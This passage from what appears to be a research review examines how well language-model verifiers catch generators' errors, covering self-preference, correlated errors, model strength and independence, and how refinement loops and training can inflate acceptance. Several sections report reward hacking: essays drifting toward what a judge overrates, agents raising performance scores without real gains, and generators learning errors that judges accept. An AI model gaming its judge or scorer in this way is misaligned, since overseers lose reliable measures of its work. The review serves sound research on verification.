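B and C have the same amount of knowledge, but B accepts four times as many of the generator's wrong answers. The rates at which wrong answers are accepted stay the same if the generator checks B's or C's answers instead.

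C's independence leads to false rejections, because most of its mistakes fall on questions that the generator got right. D shares 80% of its errors with the generator, as B does, but it makes only a third as many. Its false positive rate is nearly as low as C's, and it rejects almost no right answers. We therefore can't tell from a low f alone whether a verifier is strong or merely different from the generator, and it helps to look at t as well.

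Real verifiers also read the generator's working, so they can spot an error in a problem they couldn't have solved, or accept a plausible mistake they wouldn't have made. Still, *Variation in Verification* includes case studies suggesting that language models often check an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing results.

### Do models accept their own mistakes more readily?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output. To measure it, one has to rule out two other explanations: the judge might accept almost anything, or any judge might miss the model's mistakes.

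*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this for questions about medical images. It collected wrong answers from six small open-weight models that can read images, and had every model judge all of them. The verifier saw each answer in a fresh context, with no indication of which model had written it. A statistical model then separated the effect of a model judging its own error from how lenient each verifier was in general and how plausible each generator's errors were in general.

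All six models were more likely to accept a wrong answer when they had produced it, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher. At those ratios, a verifier that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

The cause seems to be repeated error more than a preference for a familiar style. When the researchers hid the wrong answer and asked the model to solve the question again, it gave the same or a compatible answer in 79% of cases. This is very close to verifier B in the table and is the clearest evidence that independence matters, though it comes from small models and one unusual kind of question.

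*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) describes a different problem, in which a model could catch an error but doesn't because the error is in its own text. Tsui compared how models handle errors in their own output and in text from outside. On logical deduction and object tracking, the average "blind spot", a measure of how much less often models corrected errors in their own text, was 62.8%. Errors from outside also prompted 180% more words of correction on grade-school arithmetic and 74% more on a harder set of mathematics problems. Forcing the model to continue with a word such as "But" or "However" made it more likely to correct itself, so it already had the ability to do so.

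This blind spot can't explain the result of Jin and colleagues, because their verifiers always judged answers in a fresh context. But it does mean that a verifier can be independent of the generator in at least two ways, by having a different context or by being a different model.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tries to separate strength from independence, using 900 review sessions on code and documents with planted errors. The same model in a fresh context did best on code, and a different model did best on documents. Together, one review of each kind found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh-context reviews by the same model. This is weak evidence that a second model helps, because the result depends a lot on which runs are paired. The three same-model runs matched 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the paper acknowledges that its headline pairing is among the higher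 ones.

### Checking within and across model families

Lu and colleagues ran a much broader comparison on nine benchmarks, using 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They distinguished self-checking, checking by a different-sized model from the same family (Qwen3, for example), and checking by a model from another family. The main comparison used 21 models from four families, all trained further after pretraining. Each verifier reasoned about the answer before calling it correct or incorrect.

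Cross-family checking had the largest verifier gain and self-checking the smallest. Models that were better at solving the problems had higher false positive rates when checking themselves or their own family, and slightly lower rates when checking other families. Lu and colleagues conclude that verifiers are biased towards solutions that resemble their own, and advise choosing a verifier that "thinks differently" from the generator.

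The advice may well be right, but the difference in gain would appear even without any bias. Consider two invented models from different families. The strong one answers 90% of questions correctly, and as a verifier it has t = 90% and f = 20%. The weak one answers 40% correctly and has t = 70% and f = 50%. Neither treats its own answers differently. These are the verifier gains, in percentage points:

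| | Checks the strong model's answers | Checks the weak model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong verifier | +7.6 | +35.0 |
| Weak verifier | +2.6 | +8.3 |

The two self-checks gain 7.9 points on average, compared with 18.8 for the two cross-checks. Self-checking pairs either a good verifier with answers that need little improvement or a poor verifier with answers that need a lot. Only cross-checking pairs a good verifier with a poor generator, and that combination supplies nearly all of the gain.

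Same-family checking also mixes strong and weak models, so its smaller gain is better evidence for independence than the self-checking result is. But families differ in average strength, so strength could still explain part of the difference.

This example doesn't explain the false positive rates, because it assumes f is the same no matter whose answers the verifier checks. In practice, stronger models' errors are harder to catch, as Iyengar found with unit tests. So when models check their own answers, f could rise with ability even if each model judged all answers by the same standard.

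Lu and colleagues also measured similarity directly for 12 of the models. They converted each solution into a list of numbers that represents its content, then calculated how close two models' solutions to the same problems were. The more similar the generator and verifier were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted, both within families (24 pairs) and across them (108 pairs). Across families, the verifier gain was also smaller when the two models were more similar.

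Two strong models may write similar solutions, and strong models' errors are harder for any verifier to detect. An appendix partly addresses this by replacing the similarity score with a measure of how predictable the generator's text is to the verifier, and subtracting each generator's average across all verifiers. After this adjustment, a generator whose errors every verifier misses shouldn't produce the correlation by itself. False positives still rose with similarity in both settings. The gain still fell with similarity across families, but rose very slightly within them. Unlike the analysis by Jin and colleagues, the adjustment doesn't account for verifiers that are lenient towards every generator.

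A family name is only a rough guide to independence. The "DeepSeek" models in the experiment are Qwen models further trained on DeepSeek-R1 output, yet a DeepSeek model checking a Qwen2.5 model counts as cross-family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and found more agreement between models that share a developer or base architecture.

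It also found more agreement between accurate models, which makes it harder to find a verifier that is both strong and independent. The paper notes that some wrong answers are closer to being right than others, so accurate models may converge on the same near misses. Using many models doesn't guarantee many independent opinions either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates that ten judges supplied about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

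Outside checks show a similar advantage with newer models. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of models from other families chose among DeepSeek-V3.2's answers better than DeepSeek-V3.2 did on all seven benchmarks. The paper takes this as confirmation that a model can't judge its own answers. But some of the panel's advantage may come from using several models instead of one.

### Why reasoning training might weaken self-checks

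Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after reasoning training, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. The training improved their problem solving by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3, and they rejected fewer correct answers. But their false positive rates rose and their verifier gains fell when they checked their own answers. Their gains grew when they checked answers from other model families, especially for Qwen3.

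The paper suggests that these models already check their work while solving, so a second check adds little. To test this, the researchers searched each solution for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong".

| Family | Solutions with a self-checking phrase | Gain from a separate self-check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 96% | Minimal |
| DeepSeek | 73% | Minimal |
| Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | 1–2% | Some |

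This could raise f without making the model a worse judge. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a separate self-check would accept all 60 and catch 24 of the 40 errors. Its false positive rate, f, is 40%, and its verifier gain is 19 points. Now suppose training teaches the model to run the same check while solving and fix the errors it finds. It gets 84 questions right, and the remaining 16 errors are the ones the check misses. A second check accepts all 16, so f is 100% and the gain is zero. The model can still detect the same errors as before, but it now corrects them before giving its first answer.

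An outside verifier with different blind spots could still catch some of those 16 errors, which fits the larger cross-family gains. The gains also fit a simpler explanation, which is that reasoning training makes a model a better verifier in general but leaves it with fewer and subtler errors of its own to find.

We can't choose between these explanations from the phrase counts, because they cover only four families, and the two that check themselves most are also the strongest. A "wait" may also be a habit of style rather than a real check. A better test would turn checking on and off in the same model. Qwen3 has a mode without extended reasoning, so researchers could test whether a second check becomes useful again when the first answer comes from that mode.

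### What a larger verifier adds

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied verifier strength within one model family. The researchers drew 128 answers per question from a generator, had a verifier score each answer once, discarded the low-scoring ones, and measured how much more accurate the remaining answers were than the full set. They call this difference the generation-verification gap. It is the same idea as verifier gain, except that the verifier gives scores.

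These are the gaps for the Qwen-2 family on GSM8K, in percentage points. The score here is the probability that the verifier assigns to the word "Correct".

| Generator | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | +3.4 | +8.4 | +13.4 | +24.9 |
| 1.5B | +5.2 | +5.3 | +11.8 | +21.6 |
| 7B | +4.9 | +5.3 | +4.7 | +11.5 |
| 72B | −4.1 | −1.5 | +1.0 | +2.4 |

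The gain usually rises as the verifier gets stronger (left to right) and usually falls as the generator gets stronger (top to bottom), partly because a stronger generator leaves fewer errors to remove. The Llama-2 family shows much the same pattern. A larger verifier can therefore produce a large gain even when it comes from the same family as the generator.

There is also a hint of self-preference in the third row. The 7B model gained slightly less from checking itself than from the 1.5B model, or even the 0.5B model. When the verifiers instead reasoned and then gave a score out of ten, this disappeared: the four gains for the 7B generator were −1.4, +1.6, +2.0 and +5.3. A difference of half a point that depends on the scoring method is not much to go on. (All the models that Song and colleagues tested gave their own answers a score of 10 more often than any other score.)

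*Mind the Gap* reports that self-checking improves steadily with pretraining compute, while Lu and colleagues found no greater gain for stronger models. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the older models in the earlier study, but part of it may simply come from how the gain is measured. *Mind the Gap* found the steady improvement in the relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement, and saw no similar trend in the absolute gap. If self-checking raises one model from 40% to 46% and another from 90% to 93%, the second gains fewer points but removes 30% of its errors, compared with 10% for the first.

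The experiments in *Mind the Gap* used base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. For later models, size is a less reliable guide to how well a model verifies answers. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, larger models within a family rejected fewer right answers, but their false positive rates were inconsistent and often rose. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* found the same pattern when Llama models checked their own answers, with larger models accepting more right answers but also more wrong ones.

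### Strong generators make better-hidden mistakes

*Variation in Verification* examined the generator's role more carefully. It used 15 models, each as both generator and verifier, on mathematics, knowledge questions and reasoning in ordinary language. Strong models mostly fail on hard questions, so a fair comparison of how detectable different models' errors are has to use the same questions for every model. The researchers therefore kept only questions that every generator had answered wrongly at least once, and took one wrong answer per question from each generator.

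On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, so its false positive rate rose from 32% to 83% on the same questions. Qwen3-32B and the verifier come from the same developer, so similarity between the two models might account for some of that rise. But the same pattern held for nearly all the verifiers, including those from other developers, so generator strength must explain much of it.

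The paper's examples suggest why. A weak model's wrong solution often contradicts itself, but a strong model may overlook one case near the start and then reason consistently to the end. A verifier that overlooks the same case will find nothing wrong.

Verifiers also accepted fewer right answers as questions got harder, with no clear trend in how many wrong ones they accepted. A verifier that compares the answer with its own attempt would behave like this, since its attempt is wrong more often on hard questions and it then rejects right answers that don't match.

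Overall, models that solved more problems were also better verifiers. This relationship was nearly linear on questions of medium difficulty but almost vanished on hard ones. In mathematics, balanced accuracy (the average of t and 1 − f) levelled off at about 65%, however good the verifier was at solving problems.

The researchers also compared GPT-4o with the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers. GPT-4o's advantage was largest for weak and medium generators on questions of medium difficulty. On these questions, a verifier could make up for much of a generator's weakness. For example, on one band of mathematics problems, GPT-4o's checks cut the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

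For easy questions, very hard questions and strong generators, the two verifiers did almost equally well, mostly because neither helped much. With Qwen2.5-72B as the generator, the gains peaked at about 10 points. GPT-4o had no clear advantage, although both explanations would predict one, since it was the stronger verifier and came from a different family. On the language reasoning questions, the small Qwen model even caught more of Qwen2.5-72B's errors than GPT-4o did.

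The paper's conclusion that larger verifiers can't overcome some basic limits of verification goes further than its evidence. GPT-4o was far stronger than the other verifier, but not far stronger than the best generators. If the advantage depends on how much stronger the verifier is than the generator, as the Qwen-2 table suggests, then this experiment hardly tested a strong verifier on strong generators' answers.

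### Nine kinds of check and one unclear rate

In *ReFlect*, Huang reports a result that seems to count against both explanations. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B attempted 300 problems each, and nine kinds of check judged their answers. The checks included written critique, running code, fixed formatting rules, a second language model and combinations of these. All nine had false positive rates between 76% and 98%. Huang concludes that the difficulty lies in verification itself, and that the second model's result rules out correlated errors.

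The reported rate is not f, and the paper's counts don't fit the appendix's definition (a fraction of all problems) either. When the second model checked Llama's answers, the loop revised 77 of the 300. If the loop revised every answer the checker rejected, the checker accepted 223. But the reported rate of 84% would be 252 of the 300, more than the checker accepted.

The counts do fit the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which is 1 − precision. On that reading, the checker accepted 187 wrong answers and 36 right ones. Revision produced another 12, for a total of 48 right answers, or 16%. The reported accuracy is 17.8%, which includes partial credit.

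Only about 18% of answers are right, so a verifier that accepted everything would score 82% on this measure. One that accepted every right answer and only half of the wrong ones would still score 69%. When the generator is wrong this often, we should expect rates in a narrow, high band, and they are of little use for comparing the nine checks.

A study of logic puzzles by Ishay and Lee shows the opposite case. Its "false-accept rate", the share of approved outputs that were wrong, was 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an accurate generator, and 37% for DeepSeek V3, a poor one. But Gemini had the worse f. It had approved 50 of at most 61 wrong final outputs, or 82%, while DeepSeek V3 had approved 249 of about 582, or 43%. These counts cover only outputs left at the end of a loop, so they leave out errors the models had already caught and repaired.

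One of the nine checks in *ReFlect* had access to the true answer, but its false positive rate was still 87%. Such a check should accept almost no wrong answers, whichever definition applies, so the rate must include something other than the verifier's mistakes. Partial credit may explain some of it. The appendix counts any score below 1.0 as wrong, and on questions about scientific papers the score measures word overlap with a reference answer, so accepting a good answer in different words would count as a false positive.

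The counts still allow a rough estimate of f for the second model. If all 77 answers it rejected were wrong, it accepted 187 of 264 wrong answers, or 71%. If some were right, f was higher. For the strictest combination of checks on Qwen's answers, the same calculation gives a minimum of 56%. So these verifiers were probably lenient, but *ReFlect* doesn't establish that they were equally lenient.

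The result doesn't rule out correlated errors either. The second model, GPT-4o-mini, solved 26% of the problems when it answered directly, compared with 31% for Llama and 35% for Qwen. A weak checker can miss errors for lack of knowledge even if it shares none of the generator's mistakes. At most, the result shows that checking with a different model may not help on problems this hard if that model is no stronger than the generator.

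### Tasks where checking is easier than solving

A verifier needs less strength if the task has a shortcut for checking. Solving a Sudoku can take a long search, but anyone can check a completed grid by looking for repeated numbers. Lu and colleagues found the largest verifier gains on Sudoku, 3SAT (logic puzzles that ask for true and false values satisfying a list of conditions) and two sets of mathematics problems. Gains were smaller on matrix multiplication, where checking usually means redoing the calculation, and on questions about common sense, science and social science.

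Self-verification barely helps on factual questions. If a model doesn't know who wrote a book, it usually can't tell whether the name it gave is right. Song and colleagues tested four Qwen-2 models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from web searches. Accuracy ranged from 6.5% for the smallest model to 41.5% for the largest, but no model gained as much as one percentage point by checking its own answers.

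An external verifier can help on knowledge questions if it has the knowledge the generator lacks. In *Variation in Verification*, checks by GPT-4o reduced the gap between weak and strong generators by 40–50% on these questions. Strength here largely means having more factual knowledge. Independence also helps if the two models have different knowledge, since a verifier with the same overall score as the generator could still supply some of the missing facts.

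Images can be as hard to check as facts. A model that misreads a scan while answering will probably misread it while checking, because both tasks depend on seeing the same detail. The verifiers that Jin and colleagues tested accepted 71% of wrong answers on average. In a separate comparison, false positive rates were 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general ones.

A shortcut for checking answers helps only if the verifier can carry it out. Song and colleagues also gave their models small 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. The 72B Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers with its own checks added 17 points. The three smaller models gained nothing. They couldn't reliably check a grid of 16 numbers, even when given the rules for checking it.

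### An experiment that would separate the two

The most direct test would compare verifiers of different sizes from the generator's own family with equally able verifiers from another family. Existing studies each cover part of this. Song and colleagues varied size within two families, but they used older base models and reported gains rather than t and f. Lu and colleagues measured t and f for many sizes, but averaged them over sets of generators that change with the verifier. For instance, the largest model in a family checks only smaller models from that family, while the smallest checks only larger ones.

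A cleaner version could work like this:

1. Collect right and wrong answers to the same questions from several generators, and keep them fixed.
2. Have every size of model from one generator's family judge all of them, each in a fresh context with the author hidden.
3. Do the same with models from a second family, chosen so that each solves the questions about as well as one of the first family's models.
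4. Have each verifier also solve every question itself, in a separate session.

If only strength matters, f should fall as verifiers get better at solving the questions, and the two families should lie on the same curve. If only independence matters, size should make little difference to f within a family, and the second family should have a lower f at every level of ability. Using several generators would allow us to subtract each verifier's general leniency, as Jin and colleagues did. A small model from the generator's family would be especially useful to test, since it is weaker than the generator but has had similar training.

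The fourth step would show whether the verifier's own mistakes explain which wrong answers it misses. The generator's wrong answers fall into three groups, depending on whether the verifier's own answer is right, wrong in the same way or wrong in a different way. In the first table of this section, f is the size of the second group. If real verifiers behave like that, strength and independence both reduce f, and one could choose a verifier by counting how often it repeats the generator's mistakes.

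## Does the verifier stay as reliable as the loop runs?

An answer that a verifier accepts in the third round is usually less likely to be right than one it accepts in the first, even if the verifier judges every answer by the same standard. Easy problems leave the loop early, so later rounds consist mostly of hard ones. Revision and training can reduce that likelihood further by pushing the generator towards wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

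### Easy problems leave first

Take a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and a loop that draws a new answer after each rejection. There are 100 problems. The generator solves half of them 80% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. On average, the rounds go like this:

| Round | Problems left | Easy share | Generator accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
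|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 42.5% | 38.3 | 5.8 | 87% |
| 2 | 56 | 23% | 22.4% | 11.3 | 4.3 | 72% |
| 3 | 40 | 8% | 11.3% | 4.1 | 3.6 | 53% |
| 4 | 33 | 3% | 7.0% | 2.1 | 3.0 | 40% |

The verifier's likelihood ratio is 9 in every round, so precision falls only because the remaining problems are harder. As the easy ones run out, precision approaches 32%, the limit for the hard ones.

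After three rounds, 80% of all accepted answers are right, but only 53% of those accepted in the third round are. It therefore helps to know which round an accepted answer came from. From round four on, the loop accepts more wrong answers than right ones. The same effect is why some models did best with a few attempts when Stroebl and colleagues penalized wrong programs.

### Right answers that stay in the loop

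*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* measured self-verification over the rounds of a loop called Thought-ICS. A model writes a solution one step at a time, then checks the result. If it rejects the solution, it looks for the first faulty step, returns to the step before that one and continues from there. The researchers tested eight open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and common-sense questions.

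On problems where the model made more corrections before accepting an answer, the share of right answers it accepted (t) fell sharply. The share of wrong answers it rejected (1 − f) rose, so the false positive rate (f) fell.

The grouping may exaggerate this. When a problem ends after five corrections, the model has rejected five answers and accepted one. If the figures include all six verdicts, most verdicts in that group are rejections regardless of how well the model judges.

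Selection can also lower t without any change in the verifier. Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of right answers to some problems and 40% of right answers to others, and the loop starts with 100 right answers of each kind. In the first round, it accepts 67.5% of them overall. That leaves 5 answers of the first kind and 60 of the second, so if revision leaves them right, it accepts about 44% in the next round. Selection also lowers f, because the wrong answers that the verifier can't catch leave the loop early.

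The harm to right answers was real, though. Averaged over rounds, t was 66.9% and f was 31.7%. The loop spoiled 10.9% of the answers that were right at first and fixed 6.2% of those that were wrong. (With these rates, accuracy falls if more than about 36% of first answers are right.) Most of the damage came from loops that ended without an acceptance:

| How the loop ended | Right first answers that ended wrong | Wrong first answers that ended right |
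|---|---|---|
| The model accepted an answer | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| The model rejected the answer but found no faulty step | 51.3% | 2.0% |
| The loop reached its round limit | 77.4% | 5.4% |

The researchers therefore returned the first answer whenever the loop ended in either of the last two ways, and the loop then fixed more answers than it broke in nearly every round. Voting helped less. When they revised only if all nine verdicts were rejections, the loop broke 6.0% of right answers but fixed only 3.5% of wrong ones.

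Asking a verifier to check again can also produce false rejections. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), a model reviewed 30 pieces of work with about five known errors each. A single review found 2.6 of the errors on average and reported 5.2 that weren't there. A second round, in which the model could see the earlier questions and answers, increased the real errors found by 15%, to 3.0, and the false alarms by 62%, to 8.5.

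### Revisions that satisfy the judge

In a loop with critiques, the generator gets some information from each critique about what the judge rewards. It can then raise its score by improving the answer or by adding more of what the judge overrates. The second is known as reward hacking.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested this on 23 college application essays. For five rounds, one copy of a model scored each essay against a rubric and wrote feedback, and another copy rewrote the essay. Human raters scored every version using the same rubric, and no rater saw two versions from the same run.

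With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose far above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and human scores for its later versions were rising.

The researchers also had GPT-3.5 score each version without the history of earlier drafts and feedback. These scores stayed close to the human ones. The paper suggests that because the writer and the judge are the same model, they drift towards text that both overrate. But if the essays had drifted that way, GPT-3.5 should have overrated them without the history too. It seems more likely that the history inflated the judge's scores.

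Programs that score the work can also become less reliable as the loop runs. *SpecBench* (2026) includes a study of agents that repeatedly rewrote code to raise a performance score, using feedback from running it. In 73.8% of optimisations on KernelBench, a set of tasks for graphics processors, and 46.8% on ALE-Bench, which covers optimisation algorithms, the score improved without any gain on the real task. Some of these higher scores may be due to luck rather than exploits, since an agent that keeps its best-scoring version also keeps any measurement errors that raised the score.

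Some verifiers do stay reliable when judging revisions. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) used a separate critic model to check a verifier's decisions to accept or reject revisions in a writing task. The critic preferred the revision to the draft in about 70% of accepted cases and 52% of rejected ones. With the smaller of two generators, the verifier accepted 33 revisions that lowered the critic's score and rejected 132 that would have raised it, so it erred mostly towards caution. However, these figures pool all the decisions, so they can't show whether reliability declined over rounds.

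### Does a shared history make it worse?

Pan and colleagues also varied whether the GPT-3.5 writer and judge each saw the last round or the last three. When both saw the same number of rounds, the judge's scores clearly diverged from the human ones, more so with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap wasn't statistically significant.

With 23 essays per setting, that result is weak evidence that the gap disappeared. It also fits poorly with the idea that history alone inflates the scores, because a judge given three rounds has more history than a judge given one. So sharing context seemed to make reward hacking worse, but the experiment doesn't establish why.

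Newer results are mixed. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts, and had a model review them either in the session that produced them or in a fresh one. These are the F1 scores:

| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh session | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

The fresh session was significantly better than a second review in the same session, but not significantly better than a single review. In the paper's first version it appeared to be better than a single review, but that advantage came from the first of three runs. *When Does a Second Model Help?* points out that this comparison also changed whether the reviewer could see the original request.

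That request can matter a great deal. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026), a reviewer that had the conversation behind a design document caught 94.8% of the decisions missing from the document, compared with 62.4% for a reviewer that had only the document. When the document contradicted a requirement that appeared only in the conversation, the reviewer with the conversation caught 416 of 423 conflicts and the other caught one. The two reviewers did almost equally well on defects visible in the document itself.

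Earlier verdicts may be the harmful part of a shared history. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) gave judges a randomly chosen low score, presented as a previous evaluation of the work, and concluded that prior scores compromise the judge's independence. A judge probably needs to know what the user asked for, but not the last draft's score.

### When accepted answers become training data

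A false positive in a refinement loop leaves one answer wrong. If developers then train the generator on the accepted answers, the generator can also learn to repeat the error.

In an idealised example, the generator initially gets 40% of its answers right. The verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, except for one kind of wrong answer that it always accepts. That kind initially makes up 1% of the generator's output. After each round, training gives the generator's output the same mix of answer types as the accepted answers.

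| Rounds of training | Right answers | f | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 12% | 43% |
| 1 | 84% | 23% | 79% |
| 3 | 96% | 95% | 90% |
| 10 | 93% | nearly 100% | 91% |
| 35 | 50% | nearly 100% | 95% |
| 60 | 7% | nearly 100% | 99% |

Training first removes the ordinary mistakes, so accuracy rises quickly. But the verifier accepts its favoured mistake slightly more often than a right answer, so that mistake gradually replaces right answers. The acceptance rate keeps rising, so someone who watched only that rate would think the model was steadily improving. If the verifier had accepted 10% of every kind of wrong answer, accuracy would have approached 100%.

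*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar late collapse when a model's own evaluations supplied the reward. Accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply while the reward kept increasing. Including true answers for 1% of the training questions prevented the collapse.

In Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, accuracy never rose at all. Zhou had Qwen3-4B write answers to grade-school arithmetic problems and judge them without seeing the true answers, then trained it to prefer the accepted ones. The share it accepted went from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Other models then judged the same answers:

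| Judge | f before training | f after | t/f before | t/f after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the generator) | 65% | 91% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Judges from other model families also accepted the errors that Qwen3-4B learned to produce, and after training, acceptance by any of these judges was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, this inflation did not occur, and accuracy rose by 3 points.

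Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by using an answer format that suppressed reasoning. When reasoning was allowed, the generator was right 84% of the time and the acceptance rate exceeded its accuracy by only 8.6 points after training. This gap can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so the risk is greatest on tasks the generator usually fails. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge, the acceptance rate became inflated in only three of five runs.

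The judge, Qwen3-4B, was able to catch these errors, since it could solve 93% of the problems when it reasoned for itself. When told to recompute the answer before judging, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%. Seeing the proposed answer had apparently biased its judgement.

Even without any training, a judge's acceptance rate can also rise much more than the share of programs that work. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B choose among 16 of its own programs for each problem. The judge accepted about 88% of the chosen programs, compared with 47% of single attempts, but the share that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

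Stronger judges may be harder to fool with cruder tricks. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), the habits a model had learned to score well with a small judge were less effective with a much stronger one. Qwen3-14B also accepted fewer of Zhou's wrong answers than the smaller Qwen model did, though it still accepted most.

### How much error can training tolerate?

*Checking the Checkers* brings together 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, where a model writes several answers to a question and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If errors are random, right answers earn an average reward of t and wrong ones f. Training compares the answers, so its signal is proportional to t − f. Training favours right answers when this difference is positive and wrong answers when it is negative. When it is zero, the model learns nothing from the reward.

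Verifiers differ in the kind of error they tend to make. Rule-based checkers that compare an answer with a known one are rarely wrong when they accept (precision of at least 99% in mathematics), but they reject 7–14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42–65% in general science. Model judges more often err by accepting wrong answers, and superficial text alone can cause some of them to do so.

The synthesis reports these effects on training:

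| Verifier error | Result |
|---|---|
| Random: reversed rewards on 40% of questions (Qwen2.5-7B) | 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with correct rewards |
| Random: reversed rewards on 30% of questions (Llama-3.1-8B) | Collapse |
| The model's own wrong answers as the "true" answers for 10% of questions | Loss of 1.5 points |
| The same for all questions | Loss of 9.8 points |
| Natural gaps in unit tests | Training reward inflated by 8.4 points, held-out accuracy almost unchanged |
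| Acceptance of a kind of wrong answer that the model can learn to produce | 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct verifier |

Some papers conclude that an imperfect verifier is good enough, and others that noisy data is destructive. *Checking the Checkers* argues that most of them describe different kinds of error. Random errors mainly slow learning, whereas errors that the model can discover and repeat can halt or reverse it. The initial false positive rate, which was only 12% in the idealised example above, is a poor guide to which will happen.

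With t − f at 0.4, theory predicts that Llama-3.1-8B would learn slowly, but it collapsed. Errors do more harm when they fall on individual answers than on whole groups of answers. Reversing the rewards for 10% of individual answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing them for up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points. Researchers still disagree about whether to choose a verifier for its precision or for its t − f. In one comparison on code with t − f fixed at 0.3, accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false positives, against 20.8% with no errors. This result slightly favours a low f.

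Some direct evidence suggests that verifiers get worse during training. When a weak model judged medical answers against a list of criteria, it newly credited some criteria that the answers didn't meet, and the share of these errors among all newly credited criteria grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. In the synthesis, decline during training is a hypothesis for judges that have a reference answer to compare with.

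Testing a verifier once, before training, is therefore not enough, and the test itself may overstate the verifier's reliability. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that its developers adjusted until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a sample of 15 code repositories. It agreed on 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the full set included the sample, the judge agreed on only 16 of the other 39 repositories.

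Rising accuracy doesn't prove that the verifier is good either. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, close to the 29.1 points from true rewards, but they barely helped or even harmed models from other families. Researchers still dispute the reasons, and one possibility is that the model had already seen the test problems. This seriously weakens the evidence as a whole, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

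### Training on the majority answer

A model can also train without a verifier model by treating its own most common answer as correct. The majority vote then acts as the verifier, and its false positive rate can rise even though the voting rule never changes.

Suppose a model answers a hard question 16 times and is wrong every time. At first its answers vary, and the most common one appears four times. The vote accepts those four and rejects the other 12, so f is 25% on this question. Training makes that answer more common. Once it appears 15 times out of 16, f is 94%, and the model has almost no other answers left to learn from.

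Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, call this the consensus trap. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B on majority answers, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%, while the majority answer was right about 70% of the time throughout.

Their alternative, CoVerRL, trains one model as both generator and verifier:

1. The model answers each question 32 times, and the most common answer becomes the provisional label.
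2. The same model checks up to eight solutions that reach this answer. If it doesn't accept more than half of them, training skips the question.
3. The model learns to accept solutions with the majority answer and to reject one with the rarest answer, using equal numbers of each. It also practises revising solutions that it has rejected.

With CoVerRL, more than 90% of rewards stayed correct, and the share of correct majority labels rose from 75% to 88%. Some of that rise may come from skipping hard questions. But accuracy on separate test questions was also higher than with majority-vote training, by an average of 4.7 to 5.9 points across three small models.

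The verifier was still weak after its false positive rate fell from about 78% to 50%, though it continued to accept about 95% of right answers. Learning to verify seems to have helped more than the filter in step 2, which removes bad labels and seems to account for only a small part of the gain. On MATH-500, final accuracy was 71.9% with the full method, 70.3% without the filter, and 64.6% without verifier training, which is no better than the 65.0% from majority voting alone.

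Verifier training can also fail in the opposite direction. When the researchers combined majority voting with an older method that didn't balance the two kinds of example, the verifier learned to reject everything, and final accuracy fell from about 45% to almost zero.

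## What can be done when no stronger verifier is available?

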